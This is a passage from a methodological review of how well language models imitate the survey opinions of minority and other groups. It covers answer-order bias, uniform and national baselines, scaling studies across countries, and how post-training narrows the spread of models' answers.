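Both models did worse than an even split when measured by their first-token probabilities. A simpler experiment suggests that a lack of knowledge about the groups isn't the main reason. Meister and colleagues told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The first-token probabilities put too much weight on one answer and were far from the number in the prompt, while the stated figures and the 30-letter sequences were much closer to it.

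All five models were post-trained, which tends to sharpen probabilities, so this is not good evidence against using first-token probabilities on base models. It does show that using the same method on a base model and a post-trained one can bias the comparison against one of them.

More accurate stated figures also don't mean better imitation, because a model can learn the figures from published polls or from journalists who write about a group. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess groups' answers to the OpinionQA and book questions, the workers were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. Matching or beating people who are guessing about others is a low standard for a model meant to replace a survey.

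The percentages a model states can also conflict with its answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three post-trained models answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. For 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one whose answer letter was most probable. Free-text answers are the most direct evidence of whether base models imitate minorities. First-token probabilities are an easier substitute, but they need more checks.

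### When the order of the options decides the answer

The main danger with lettered options is that the model's answer depends on the letters and not on the question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau runs the survey, which asks about facts such as sex, income and health insurance.

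People's answers vary much more on some of these questions than on others. They split almost evenly when asked their sex, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. A base model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions. The entropy of the answers depended mostly on the model, and it rose with model size on every question. From this result alone, a tester might have concluded that larger models represent a wider range of people.

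The rise was an artefact of how the options were ordered and labelled. All the models had a bias involving the letter "A", which was particularly strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. To remove such biases, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented each question with its options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. Base models of every size then chose each option almost equally often on every question. Suppose two models ignore the question, and the smaller one answers "A" 90% of the time while the larger one does so 60% of the time. The larger model's answers look more varied, but after averaging over both orders of a two-option question, both models give each answer 50% of the time.

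This doesn't prove that base models know nothing about these people, because the prompt was a bare census question with no hint of who was answering. The researchers were testing common practice, not looking for a better prompt. But the problem persists in newer models. Grief-Albert and colleagues first tried first-token probabilities on Qwen3 base models, and the 14-billion-parameter version did about as badly as a uniform distribution. They suspected a position bias and switched to free text.

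### Why evenly divided groups seem well represented

If a model spreads its answers almost evenly across the options, it will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data, in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA and in the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA. It offers a simpler explanation for some of OpinionQA's results. The base models seemed to best represent moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, who give the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories. People over 65 and widowed people give the least evenly spread answers within theirs. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that the base models resembled one another because they learned from similar pools of internet writers, but near-uniform answers would produce the same ranking whatever the training text.

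Stated distributions can have the same problem. Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of answers to the World Values Survey on a scale from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when answers are evenly split. Human answers averaged 0.77. The three models' stated distributions were too flat, averaging between 0.83 and 0.87, while their first-token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

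When the researchers ranked 66 countries and regions by how well they matched the stated answers of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, with no country in the prompt, Mongolia came second. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread unusually evenly, so a uniform distribution would match them well too. The last column below, calculated from the alignment scores, shows how much of the uniform distribution's error the model removes:

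| Country | Alignment of OLMo's answers | Alignment of uniform answers | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The model's raw alignment scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost equal, but it does much better on the United States when compared with uniform answers. An even split roughly matches opinion in an evenly divided country like Mongolia, so the model's match there is weak evidence that it has learned anything about Mongolians.

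Liu and colleagues instead propose mixing each model's stated distribution with its first-token probabilities. This moves Mongolia down to tenth place for the same model. But it requires fitting a weight for each model, while the uniform baseline requires only a calculation on the survey data.

### Controls for a fair test

Shuffling the options is essential whenever the model sees them. A four-option question has 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put every option in every position once: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Reversing the list is not enough, because if a model always picks the first option, averaging over the original and reversed orders gives each end of the scale 50%, which looks like a polarised public. If the answers change more between orders than between questions, the test isn't measuring opinions. Shuffling makes a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all" read oddly,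 so the results for the original order are worth publishing too.

Shuffling can't show whether the averaged answers contain any information, which is what the uniform baseline is for. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, built it into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − model's total variation distance / uniform distribution's total variation distance)

A perfect match scores 100, uniform answers score 0, and anything worse than uniform scores below 0. In the crime example, models A and B both score 33. When people's answers are almost evenly split, the denominator approaches zero and the score becomes unstable, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole dataset. On 20 datasets of survey answers and experimental choices, the best of their 45 models scored 41, and ten scored below 0. They used first-token probabilities for base models and stated distributions for post-trained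 ones, so a difference between the two types may come partly from how the models were asked.

The result can also depend on the distance measure. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested whether three base models matched the answers of the whole public and of six groups more closely than a uniform distribution did. The models were closer in 20 of the 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation distance. They tended to put their answers near the right part of the scale without getting the shares of individual options right.

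For a minority group, even the uniform baseline is too easy to beat. Suppose the national answers to the crime question are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and a minority's are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that repeats the national figures has a total variation distance of 0.10 from the minority, compared with 0.20 for uniform answers, so it would score 50 out of 100 without having learned anything about the minority. The national distribution is a better baseline, on questions where the minority's answers clearly differ from it.

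The remaining control is to check whether the model reproduces the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of their six groups, first in the human answers and then in each model's. The pairs furthest apart in the base models tended to be the same as among people (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75), but the distances were only about 70% as large. The post-trained versions roughly doubled those distances.

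The base models may shrink the differences more than that 70% suggests, because chance variation inflates all the model's distances. With about 80 usable replies per group, two groups that a model treated identically would still appear roughly 0.10 apart. The result also may not hold for smaller or less familiar minorities, since the six groups were mostly large or defined by politics (Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and upper-income people).

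Distances between groups don't show which way the groups differ. A model that reversed every scale, giving "not at all" whenever people said "a great deal", would reproduce every distance perfectly but get the opinions backwards. A tester can catch this by comparing signed differences for each option. If the share choosing "not at all" is 12 percentage points higher in the minority than in the whole public, the model's share should also be about 12 points higher for the minority.

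## Comparing models of different sizes on minority opinions

Few studies compare base models of different sizes on the opinions of groups that are rare in web text. The most careful one, by Ziems and colleagues, covers 17 countries and regions, from Canada to Myanmar. Most of the other evidence comes from post-trained models that state percentages, which tests knowledge about a group more than the ability to imitate it.

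### Training compute and survey answers

The prompt in this study resembles an unfinished interview that names the country, gives a person's answers to six multiple-choice questions about themselves, and then asks a question from the World Values Survey. One example describes a working-class millennial woman in rural Bangladesh who has a primary education and considers religion very important. The study computes the model's distribution from the probability the model gives to each complete option, including both its letter and its wording. The loss is the KL divergence between the distribution of the group's real answers and the model's distribution.

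The six questions allow more than 3,000 combinations of answers, and a group needs at least 30 respondents to be included. That is 2% of a national sample of 1,500 people, so only the most common combinations qualify. The test therefore covers countries that are rare in the training text, but mostly the most common kinds of people within them, so it can't show how well a model imitates, for example, a religious minority in Pakistan.

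Among the 85 compute-matched models, the divergence fell steadily as training compute grew from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. A straight-line fit of loss to compute, on logarithmic scales, accounted for 85% of the variation in loss (r² = 0.85). Ziems and colleagues used only the best model size at each compute budget for this fit, so it rests on far fewer than 85 points. The trend generally held for individual countries too, including Myanmar (r² = 0.9), which the training text rarely mentions.

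Part of the improvement may come from a weaker bias toward certain answer letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that small base models have this bias and that it weakens with size. A model that only lost its preference for "A" would move closer to most groups' answers without learning anything about them. Ziems and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options. Scoring the full option probably helps little, because the wording is almost certain once a model has produced the letter. The uniform and national baselines would show how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the group.

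### What the link with general capability shows

To reach larger sizes, Ziems and colleagues turned to 35 open-weight base models. They condensed each model's results on 14 or so standard benchmarks into a single score for general capability, which captured 62% of the variation between models. They then measured how well this score predicted the model's divergence from each country's answers. They also counted how often the names of ten large cities in each of eight countries appeared in a random billion tokens of web text:

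| Country | r² with general capability | Mentions of its cities |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.60 | 27,107 |
| Myanmar | 0.08 | 761 |
| Pakistan | 0.06 | 3,627 |

Among the eight countries, r² tended to be higher for those whose cities the text mentioned more often (the rank correlation was 0.8, and the ordinary correlation with the logarithm of the number of mentions was 0.7). They conclude that the current way of scaling models will underserve populations that are rare in the training text.

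The r² values don't establish this, because they measure neither how well models match a country nor how much they improve. They measure only how closely the match follows benchmark scores. Here are invented KL divergences for three models and two countries:

| | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model | r² with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Country B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

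Every model matches country B better than country A, and the strongest model improves on the weakest by more in country B. Yet country A has a perfect r², while country B's is close to zero. Similarly, in the real results, the models matched India best, with a lowest divergence of 0.23, rather than Canada, despite Canada's high r². They matched Myanmar worst, where no model got below 0.48. That figure is better evidence of poor fidelity than Myanmar's r² of 0.08.

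A low r² does mean that picking a model for its high benchmark scores is a poor way to get a good match with Pakistan or Myanmar. The r² may be low because the 35 models learned from different text. Three are from XGLM, a multilingual family that was trained partly on Urdu and Burmese and does poorly on English benchmarks. If those three matched Pakistani answers unusually well, they would lower Pakistan's r² even if every other family improved with size. The compute-matched models all learned from the same English web text, so differences in training text can't hide a trend among them. This may be why Myanmar's trend is so clear there.

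The type of benchmark also mattered. For Canada, the links were strongest with tests of everyday common sense, such as guessing what happens next in a described scene, and weakest with tests of programming and multi-step reasoning. A developer could therefore raise a model's general score by training it on more code and mathematics without improving its match with anyone's opinions.

The city counts are only a rough measure of how much a model has read from a country, because they measure text about a place, much of it by outsiders. Tunisia's cities get more mentions than South Korea's, perhaps because the name of one Tunisian city, Ariana, is also a common first name. Pakistan's cities get nearly five times as many mentions as Myanmar's, but Pakistan's r² is slightly lower. With only eight countries, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.7 runs from about zero to 0.94.

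These models are also small and old by current standards. The only one on the published list with more than 34 billion parameters is Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Age also complicates the comparison because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note, opinions change over time and a model may blend those of several periods. A newer model could therefore match a recent survey better because its training text is more recent, whatever its size.

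### Testing the projection for Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues are pessimistic about rare populations, but they estimate that the divergence for Myanmar could approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute. They start from 0.48, the lowest divergence among the 35 open models, and use a slope of −0.25 from the compute-matched models. If the divergence falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute, it reaches zero after 0.48 / 0.25 = 1.92 tenfold increases, and 10^1.92 is about 83.

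This assumes that the divergence falls along a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Such a line would go below zero after the 83-fold increase, which is impossible for a KL divergence. Elsewhere in the same paper, the formula for scaling is a power law, under which the loss shrinks by a constant proportion and never reaches zero. If −0.25 is the exponent of that law, the projection looks quite different:

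| Increase in compute | Divergence on a straight line | Divergence under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 times | −0.52 | 0.05 |

With 30 respondents and four answer options, even a perfect model would show an average divergence of about 0.05 (using natural logarithms) because of chance variation in the survey.

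The estimate also depends heavily on a slope fitted over just two tenfold increases in compute. A slope of −0.20 would raise the estimate from 83 to about 250, and a slope of −0.30 would lower it to 40. Ziems and colleagues ask readers to treat such figures as rough magnitudes. To defend them, they cite a project that extrapolated 300 times beyond its largest run and predicted a model's loss to within 0.2%. But that project predicted the loss of one further model, whereas the Myanmar estimate applies a slope from one set of models to a starting point from another.

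We can use Yi 1.5 34B to check whether the slope carries over to the open models. It was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs, roughly 7,300 times the largest budget in the controlled set. Over that increase in compute, the straight line predicts that divergence falls by almost 1.0. Yi's divergence for Myanmar was at least 0.48, since no model did better, so a controlled model at 10^20 FLOPs would need a divergence of about 1.45 under the straight line, or about 4.4 under the power law. An even split between four options is never more than 1.39 from any set of answers, so on four-option questions both values would be worse than an even split. Either the small models were that bad, or the trend flattened, or Yi learned less about Myanmar per unit of compute from its training text. None of these explanations supports using the slope to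 project further gains from 0.48.

A second projection has a similar flaw. Ziems and colleagues also had models predict how members of a long-running US panel would answer in 2019, given their answers since 1986. The best model was right 65% of the time, with a loss of 0.9. They estimate that gaining another five percentage points would require reducing the loss by 0.36, which would take over 1,000 times more compute. They also estimate that accuracy could never exceed 77%, which is roughly what their straight line from loss to accuracy predicts at zero loss. But a model with zero loss gives every real answer a probability of 100%, so it would be right every time. The line may hold near the observed losses, but it can't hold all the way to zero, so it doesn't establish a limit of 77%.

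### Behaviour that size did not improve

The same study tested models on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. Many of these experiments are bandit tasks, in which participants repeatedly choose between options with unknown payouts and learn from the results. The model reads a participant's earlier choices and predicts the next one. Overall, compute accounted for 97% of the variation in loss, the best fit of the three tests.

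Ziems and colleagues nevertheless expect that scale alone won't improve results in at least a third of the experiments. In one, a bandit task with related payouts across options, loss didn't fall as compute increased. In seven others, lower loss had little connection with higher accuracy. The second result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. If people choose the first of two options 60% of the time, seemingly at random, no model can predict more than 60% of their choices. A model that learns the exact 60/40 split will have lower loss than one that gives the first option a 90% probability, but the two will be equally accurate.

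For minority writers, the most relevant claim is that size helps less when participants are unlike the people whom models read most about. The figures for four experiments give it only partial support:

| Experiment | r² of loss with compute | r² of accuracy with loss | r² with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How schizophrenia affects choices in a bandit task | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| How people with amnesia learn categories | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
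| Whether impatience for rewards explains choices in a bandit task | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| How older adults learn categories | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

In the amnesia experiment, loss fell very predictably with compute but was almost unrelated to general capability. Ziems and colleagues contrast this experiment with the last one in the table, which they count as a success, but that one studied older adults with learning deficits, who aren't a typical population either. The third experiment studied psychology students, who are probably among the best-documented people in the research literature. The first two experiments also compare patients with other people, so a figure for the whole experiment can't show whether the models imitate the patients worse.

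Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a chosen dataset, helped separate two explanations for the weak results. Larger models might be unable to use their size on these tasks, or they might lack relevant examples. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 16 million tokens of transcripts. Among the five experiments with the weakest scaling, the largest fine-tuned model significantly beat the smallest on only one, which tested impatience. They take this as a sign that the original models had learned from the wrong mix of people. Larger models also did better after fine-tuning on two experiments that had scaled well before it, so the method could detect an effect of size.

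The flat results on the other four experiments are less conclusive because the test set had 520 transcripts for the whole collection, or around 20 per experiment, which is too few to reliably detect a modest difference. But there is other evidence that suitable data can matter more than size. In *SimBench*, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 scored 4.1 out of 100 with 8 billion parameters and 1.2 with 70 billion. Versions fine-tuned on Psych-101 scored 14.5 and 8.5. The small model with the extra data did much better than the large one without it, even though most of the benchmark is surveys and other tasks that aren't in Psych-101.

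### Twenty datasets and seven sizes

Hu and colleagues report that scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, for both base and post-trained models. The base models on their own give a less tidy picture:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Score, smallest model first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | −3.0, 5.3, 8.8, 8.8, 11.9, 12.3, 13.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13, 32 | 2.6, 13.8, 15.9 |
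| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | −16.2, −0.7, 7.7, 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 4.1, 1.2 |

Increasing model size helps most among the smallest models, many of which do worse than a uniform distribution. Above about 12 billion parameters, the gains are small, and Gemma's score falls. Llama's score also falls, but this may be an artefact of lower numerical precision. To save memory, the researchers stored the largest models' parameters at 4 bits each and the others' at 8. In a check on the post-trained Llama 8B, 4-bit storage raised the error by 0.010 in total variation distance compared with 16-bit storage, which is more than the 0.004 difference between the two Llama base models.

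Increasing model size improved predictions for specific groups about as much as for general populations. On questions about the general population of each dataset, the error of the Qwen2.5 base models fell from 0.337 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.268 at 72 billion. For groups defined by one characteristic, such as age or religion, it fell from 0.364 to 0.300. The largest model's error was 20% lower than a uniform distribution's for general populations and 17% lower for specific groups. This is mildly encouraging, but the two sets contain different questions, and a model can improve on specific groups just by learning the opinions of the country as a whole.

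Hu and colleagues also compared contested questions, on which people are evenly divided, with consensual ones, on which nearly everyone agrees. Post-trained models were more accurate than base models on consensual questions but less accurate on contested ones. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on the most consensual questions and lowered it on the most contested.

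As with evenly divided groups, base models may do well on contested questions only because their answers are close to uniform. The benchmark divides each question's error by the average error of uniform answers across the dataset. Suppose that average is 0.335. Uniform answers would then score 100 × (1 − 0.05/0.335), or 85, on a contested question where their error is 0.05, and −94 on a consensual question where it is 0.65. A model that has learned nothing about people would therefore appear excellent on contested questions and terrible on consensual ones. The comparison also pools models of many sizes, so it can't show whether increasing size helps more with one kind of question than with the other.

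The rarest opinions are found on consensual questions, not contested ones. A question on which 95% of people agree counts as strongly consensual, and a model loses very little by never giving the other 5%'s answer. Larger models could improve on consensual questions by leaving out the minority answer in this way.

### Post-trained models across countries

Scores rise much faster with size among post-trained models than among base models. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the post-trained Qwen2.5 scored 6.4 with 7 billion parameters and 27.6 with 72 billion, a gain of 21 points, while the base versions gained fewer than 5. But the post-trained models stated percentages, so their larger gain may come from knowing more about surveys and following the instructions better.

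Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the same method on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. To study size, they compared post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, along with the 72-billion version. Apart from the 1.5-billion model, which was out of line, larger models generally matched people's answers better. The paper gives exact scores for two countries, where 1 is a perfect match. In this version of the test, the prompt didn't name a country:

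| Parameters (billions) | China | Germany | Germany's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.736 | 0.016 |
| 1.5 | 0.757 | 0.768 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.740 | −0.022 |
| 7 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.027 |
| 14 | 0.816 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| 72 | 0.827 | 0.854 | 0.027 |

Scores for both countries are higher for the largest model than for the smallest, and the gap between the countries is also wider. The change in the gap is too small and uneven to be a clear trend, and differences of about 0.02 were usually not significant in the paper's tests. Some of the early gains may also mean little. *Speak vs. Know*, a later study by the same researchers, found that answers spread evenly across the options scored between 0.75 and 0.86 for the three countries discussed earlier, so the smallest models here may be doing worse than an even split.

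The gap nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues named the country to answer for in the prompt and included that country's real answers to five other questions. The 72-billion-parameter model then scored 0.860 for China and 0.862 for Germany. Naming the country without those answers left the gap at 0.028. This fits the earlier finding about rare facts and suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the model's default assumptions.

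Liu and colleagues tested whether the models' default answers match each country better than the average of all countries' answers does. Of the eight large models in their main test, three didn't beat this average for any country, and the others beat it for only a few. For most countries, including Myanmar, Egypt and Libya, the world average would be more accurate than the model's default answers.

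*CultureForest* (2026) gives the clearest statement that size doesn't close gaps between regions, although it tests knowledge of etiquette and customs, not opinions. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries and regions. One is about how a young man in Kabul should greet a female cousin at a family party. In the easy version, the model picks the best of four options. In the medium version, it must judge all four correctly, one at a time, and in the hard version it writes its own answer. As post-trained Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, average scores rose, but the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring countries didn't shrink.

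The published scores for the smallest and largest of these models, both using step-by-step reasoning, are more mixed:

| Version | Average score | Gap between best and worst country |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59 → 95 | 19 → 21 |
| Medium | 7 → 51 | 17 → 51 |
| Hard | 18 → 49 | 101 → 78 |

In the hard version, which is closest to free writing, the gap fell by more than a fifth. Scores in that version run from −100 to 100, so a gap can exceed 100. In the medium version, the gap tripled from 17 to 51, but the small model was failing almost everywhere, so its gap could hardly have been large. Chance also widens the gap, because half of the countries have 74 questions or fewer. Even a model that was equally good everywhere would show a gap of roughly 25 points at an average score of 51, and about 14 at an average of 7. The actual increase is larger than chance would produce, so real differences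 between countries probably grew in the medium version.

The questions are also limited for research on minorities because their correct answers come from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes each country's customs in general terms. A model that answered as a member of a minority with different customs would lose points.

### How every group can gain while inequality grows

In the Qwen2.5 results, the largest model had a lower error than the smallest for both China and Germany, but the gap between the two countries was wider. The error fell by 38% for China (from 0.281 to 0.173) and by 45% for Germany (from 0.264 to 0.146), so China's error went from 6% above Germany's to 18% above it. Held and colleagues found the same pattern in Nigerian and Sri Lankan English.

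A likely reason is the distinction in the formula by Rolf and colleagues between data from the group and data from everyone. Some of what a larger model learns helps with every country, such as how to follow the format, or that most people anywhere say their family is very important. What remains is mostly knowledge of the particular group, which the training text has less of for rare groups.

Models can improve at the same rate for every country and still become useful for some much sooner than for others. Suppose that a researcher will use a model in place of a pilot survey once its divergence falls to 0.10, and that divergence follows a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.25 for every country. Reaching 0.10 from the best result for each country would take about 28 times more compute for India and about 530 times more for Myanmar, although the absolute gap between their divergences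 would shrink throughout. Ziems and colleagues suggest that simulation is worth investing in for well-represented populations such as Canada's and China's, and they warn that careless use elsewhere could make social science even less representative.

Their 85 models could show directly whether larger models improve more slowly on rare populations. For each of the 17 countries, a tester would plot the ratio of that country's divergence to Canada's against compute, as in a relative scaling law. The ratio is easier to interpret here than with dialects, because a perfect model's KL divergence would be zero for every country, apart from sampling error, which the tester can estimate from the number of respondents. If the tester had also shuffled the options, a rising ratio would mean that larger models were improving more slowly on that country's opinions than on Canada's.

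## Keeping minority voices through post-training

Most of the evidence on minority opinions comes from post-trained models, so it can't show whether larger base models imitate minorities more faithfully. A chatbot may give every group the majority's answer even when its base model imitates minorities well.

### Comparing each model with its own base

In August 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on both emulation (answering as individual people) and estimation (stating a group's percentages). The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, across the whole public and six groups:

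| Model (billions of parameters) | Emulation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7), base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 (7), post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 (14), base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 (14), post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 (32), base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 (32), post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, post-trained | – | 0.142 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.271 | 0.271 |

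The base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, for the whole public and for every group. Post-training improved estimation in two of the three pairs.

Suppose a tester had only the 7-billion-parameter base model and the 32-billion-parameter post-trained one. Emulation error would seem to rise with size by 0.179, but the two base models differ by only 0.026, so nearly all of the rise comes from post-training. Estimation error would seem to fall with size by 0.093, but about two fifths of that drop comes from post-training.

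The 32-billion-parameter base model had slightly higher error than the 7-billion one when emulating the public and each of the six groups, by both total variation and Wasserstein distance. This is weak evidence that size makes emulation worse, because it comes from one pair of models and all seven results depend on the same questions and judge. But the larger model was clearly better at estimation. It had probably learned more about these groups' opinions, but the extra knowledge didn't improve its individual answers.

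Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest estimation error in the table, but Anthropic hasn't released its base model, so outsiders can't check how well the base model emulates people. The same is true of other frontier models. The largest matched comparison covered here starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. Open models aren't always well matched either. The post-trained 32-billion-parameter model above is from a later release than the post-trained 7-billion one, so we can't tell from the table whether post-training harms larger models more.

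### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, isolated the failure with a simpler task. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer "A" 70% of the time and "B" 30% of the time, and asked 200 times. It answered "A" every time. When they asked for the distribution itself, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

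Raising the temperature can't repair this. A 70/30 split between A and B requires the model's scores for them, before they become probabilities, to differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. On some tasks they differed by over 14, which makes the favoured answer more than a million times as likely as the other. Temperature divides the difference, so restoring the split would take a temperature of about 17. At 2, the highest OpenAI allows, "B" would still come up only about once in 1,100 answers.

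The same thing happened when Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it survey questions, repeating each question 50 times per person. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. Across 100 questions, the combined answers of 100 simulated people had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real poll results, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the percentages directly.

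Base models did better on the artificial tasks, though not well. In three model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average distance from the requested distribution was about 0.20 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for post-trained ones. More training alone does not explain the gap. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from its base model on trillions more tokens of ordinary text and code, had a distance of 0.17, while the post-trained version of the same base had 0.54. Jang and colleagues also added the parameter changes from post-training to the base model a quarter at a time. The distance grew as they added more, and grew further when they went beyond the full change.

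### Where the spread disappears

Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favour whichever of two answers an annotator preferred. Some recipes then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through these stages, using the Tulu 3 versions of the model. Each model received short descriptions of real people from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six World Values Survey questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so 1 means a realistic spread and 0 means that everyone gets the same answer. The table puts these results beside those of Jang and colleagues for OLMo 2, which went through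 the same kinds of stage:

| Stage | Distance from requested distribution, OLMo 2 | Spread in five Western countries, Llama/Tulu | Spread in seven other countries, Llama/Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

In Ziaei's results, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage. The damage was much greater for countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh than for Australia or Germany, a gap the base model had not shown. In OLMo 2, every stage added to the damage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The harm probably depends more on the examples and preferences used at each stage than on the type of stage, so a tester should measure after each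 stage.

An important limitation of Ziaei's main results is that the models always gave their most probable answer. If 60% of people with the same description say yes, even a perfect model used this way would output yes for all of them, and the variation within that group would disappear. The figures in the table therefore measure how much a model's most probable answer varies between descriptions, not how varied its samples would be. The base model also received a plain-text prompt while the others received a chat prompt, which may account for some of the drop.

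Some of the base model's extra spread was also unrealistic. A spread above 1 is too wide, and the model predicted individuals' answers correctly 50.3% of the time, slightly less often than always choosing each question's most common answer (52.6%). Still, its answers matched each country's distribution better than those of any other model tested, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

### Why post-training narrows the range

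Annotators tend to prefer familiar text, a habit that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. Preference training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best result under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by

e^(r/β)

and rescales. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model phrases a reply in SAE 90% of the time and in AAE 10% of the time, the reward for SAE is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of SAE rise from 9 to 1 to about 66 to 1, and the AAE share falls to 1.5%. If the rewards were equal, it would stay at 10%. The minority can therefore nearly vanish because of a mild preference that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

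Annotators also can't reward an answer they aren't shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that answers from Llama 3.3 70B leaned overwhelmingly towards the self-expression end of a standard scale of cultural values. If all the candidate answers come from such a model, annotators with more traditional values have little to choose from, and recruiting more of them doesn't help much.

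Another explanation is that post-training leaves the model with one dominant character, the Assistant. Grief-Albert and colleagues apply the account by Marks and colleagues to surveys. They suggest that a post-trained model asked to answer as a Republican produces the Assistant's idea of a Republican. This would fit their finding that post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

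But sharpening alone could produce the same doubling. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement, a difference of 20 points. Sampling both groups at a temperature of 0.5 changes these figures to 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 points, without any stereotype. A tester could separate the two explanations by sharpening the base model's answers until they were as concentrated as the post-trained model's. Any exaggeration found only in the post-trained model would then need another explanation, such as the Assistant character.

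For AAE, the reward models that score answers during training may be a cause. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and on versions a program had converted to AAE. They picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Size made no difference in the one model family tested at two sizes, where the models with 1.8 and 20 billion parameters both lost 4 points.

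All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the SAE text than to its AAE conversion. This may partly reflect how unnatural the conversions are, because the results differed on texts that people had written in AAE and others had translated into SAE. Six reward models scored the SAE version of these texts higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues scored these texts without a prompt, which is not how developers use reward models. So there is fairly good evidence that reward models score AAE less reliably, but mixed evidence that they give real AAE lower scores.

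### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether post-training harms minority writers depends partly on what a developer wants from the model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three goals:

| Goal | What the model does | How it can fail a minority |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents every reasonable answer to a question | The minority's view may not count as reasonable |
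| Steerable pluralism | Answers faithfully from a requested perspective | The answer may be a stereotype |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | A rare view stays rare, and the developer has to choose the population |

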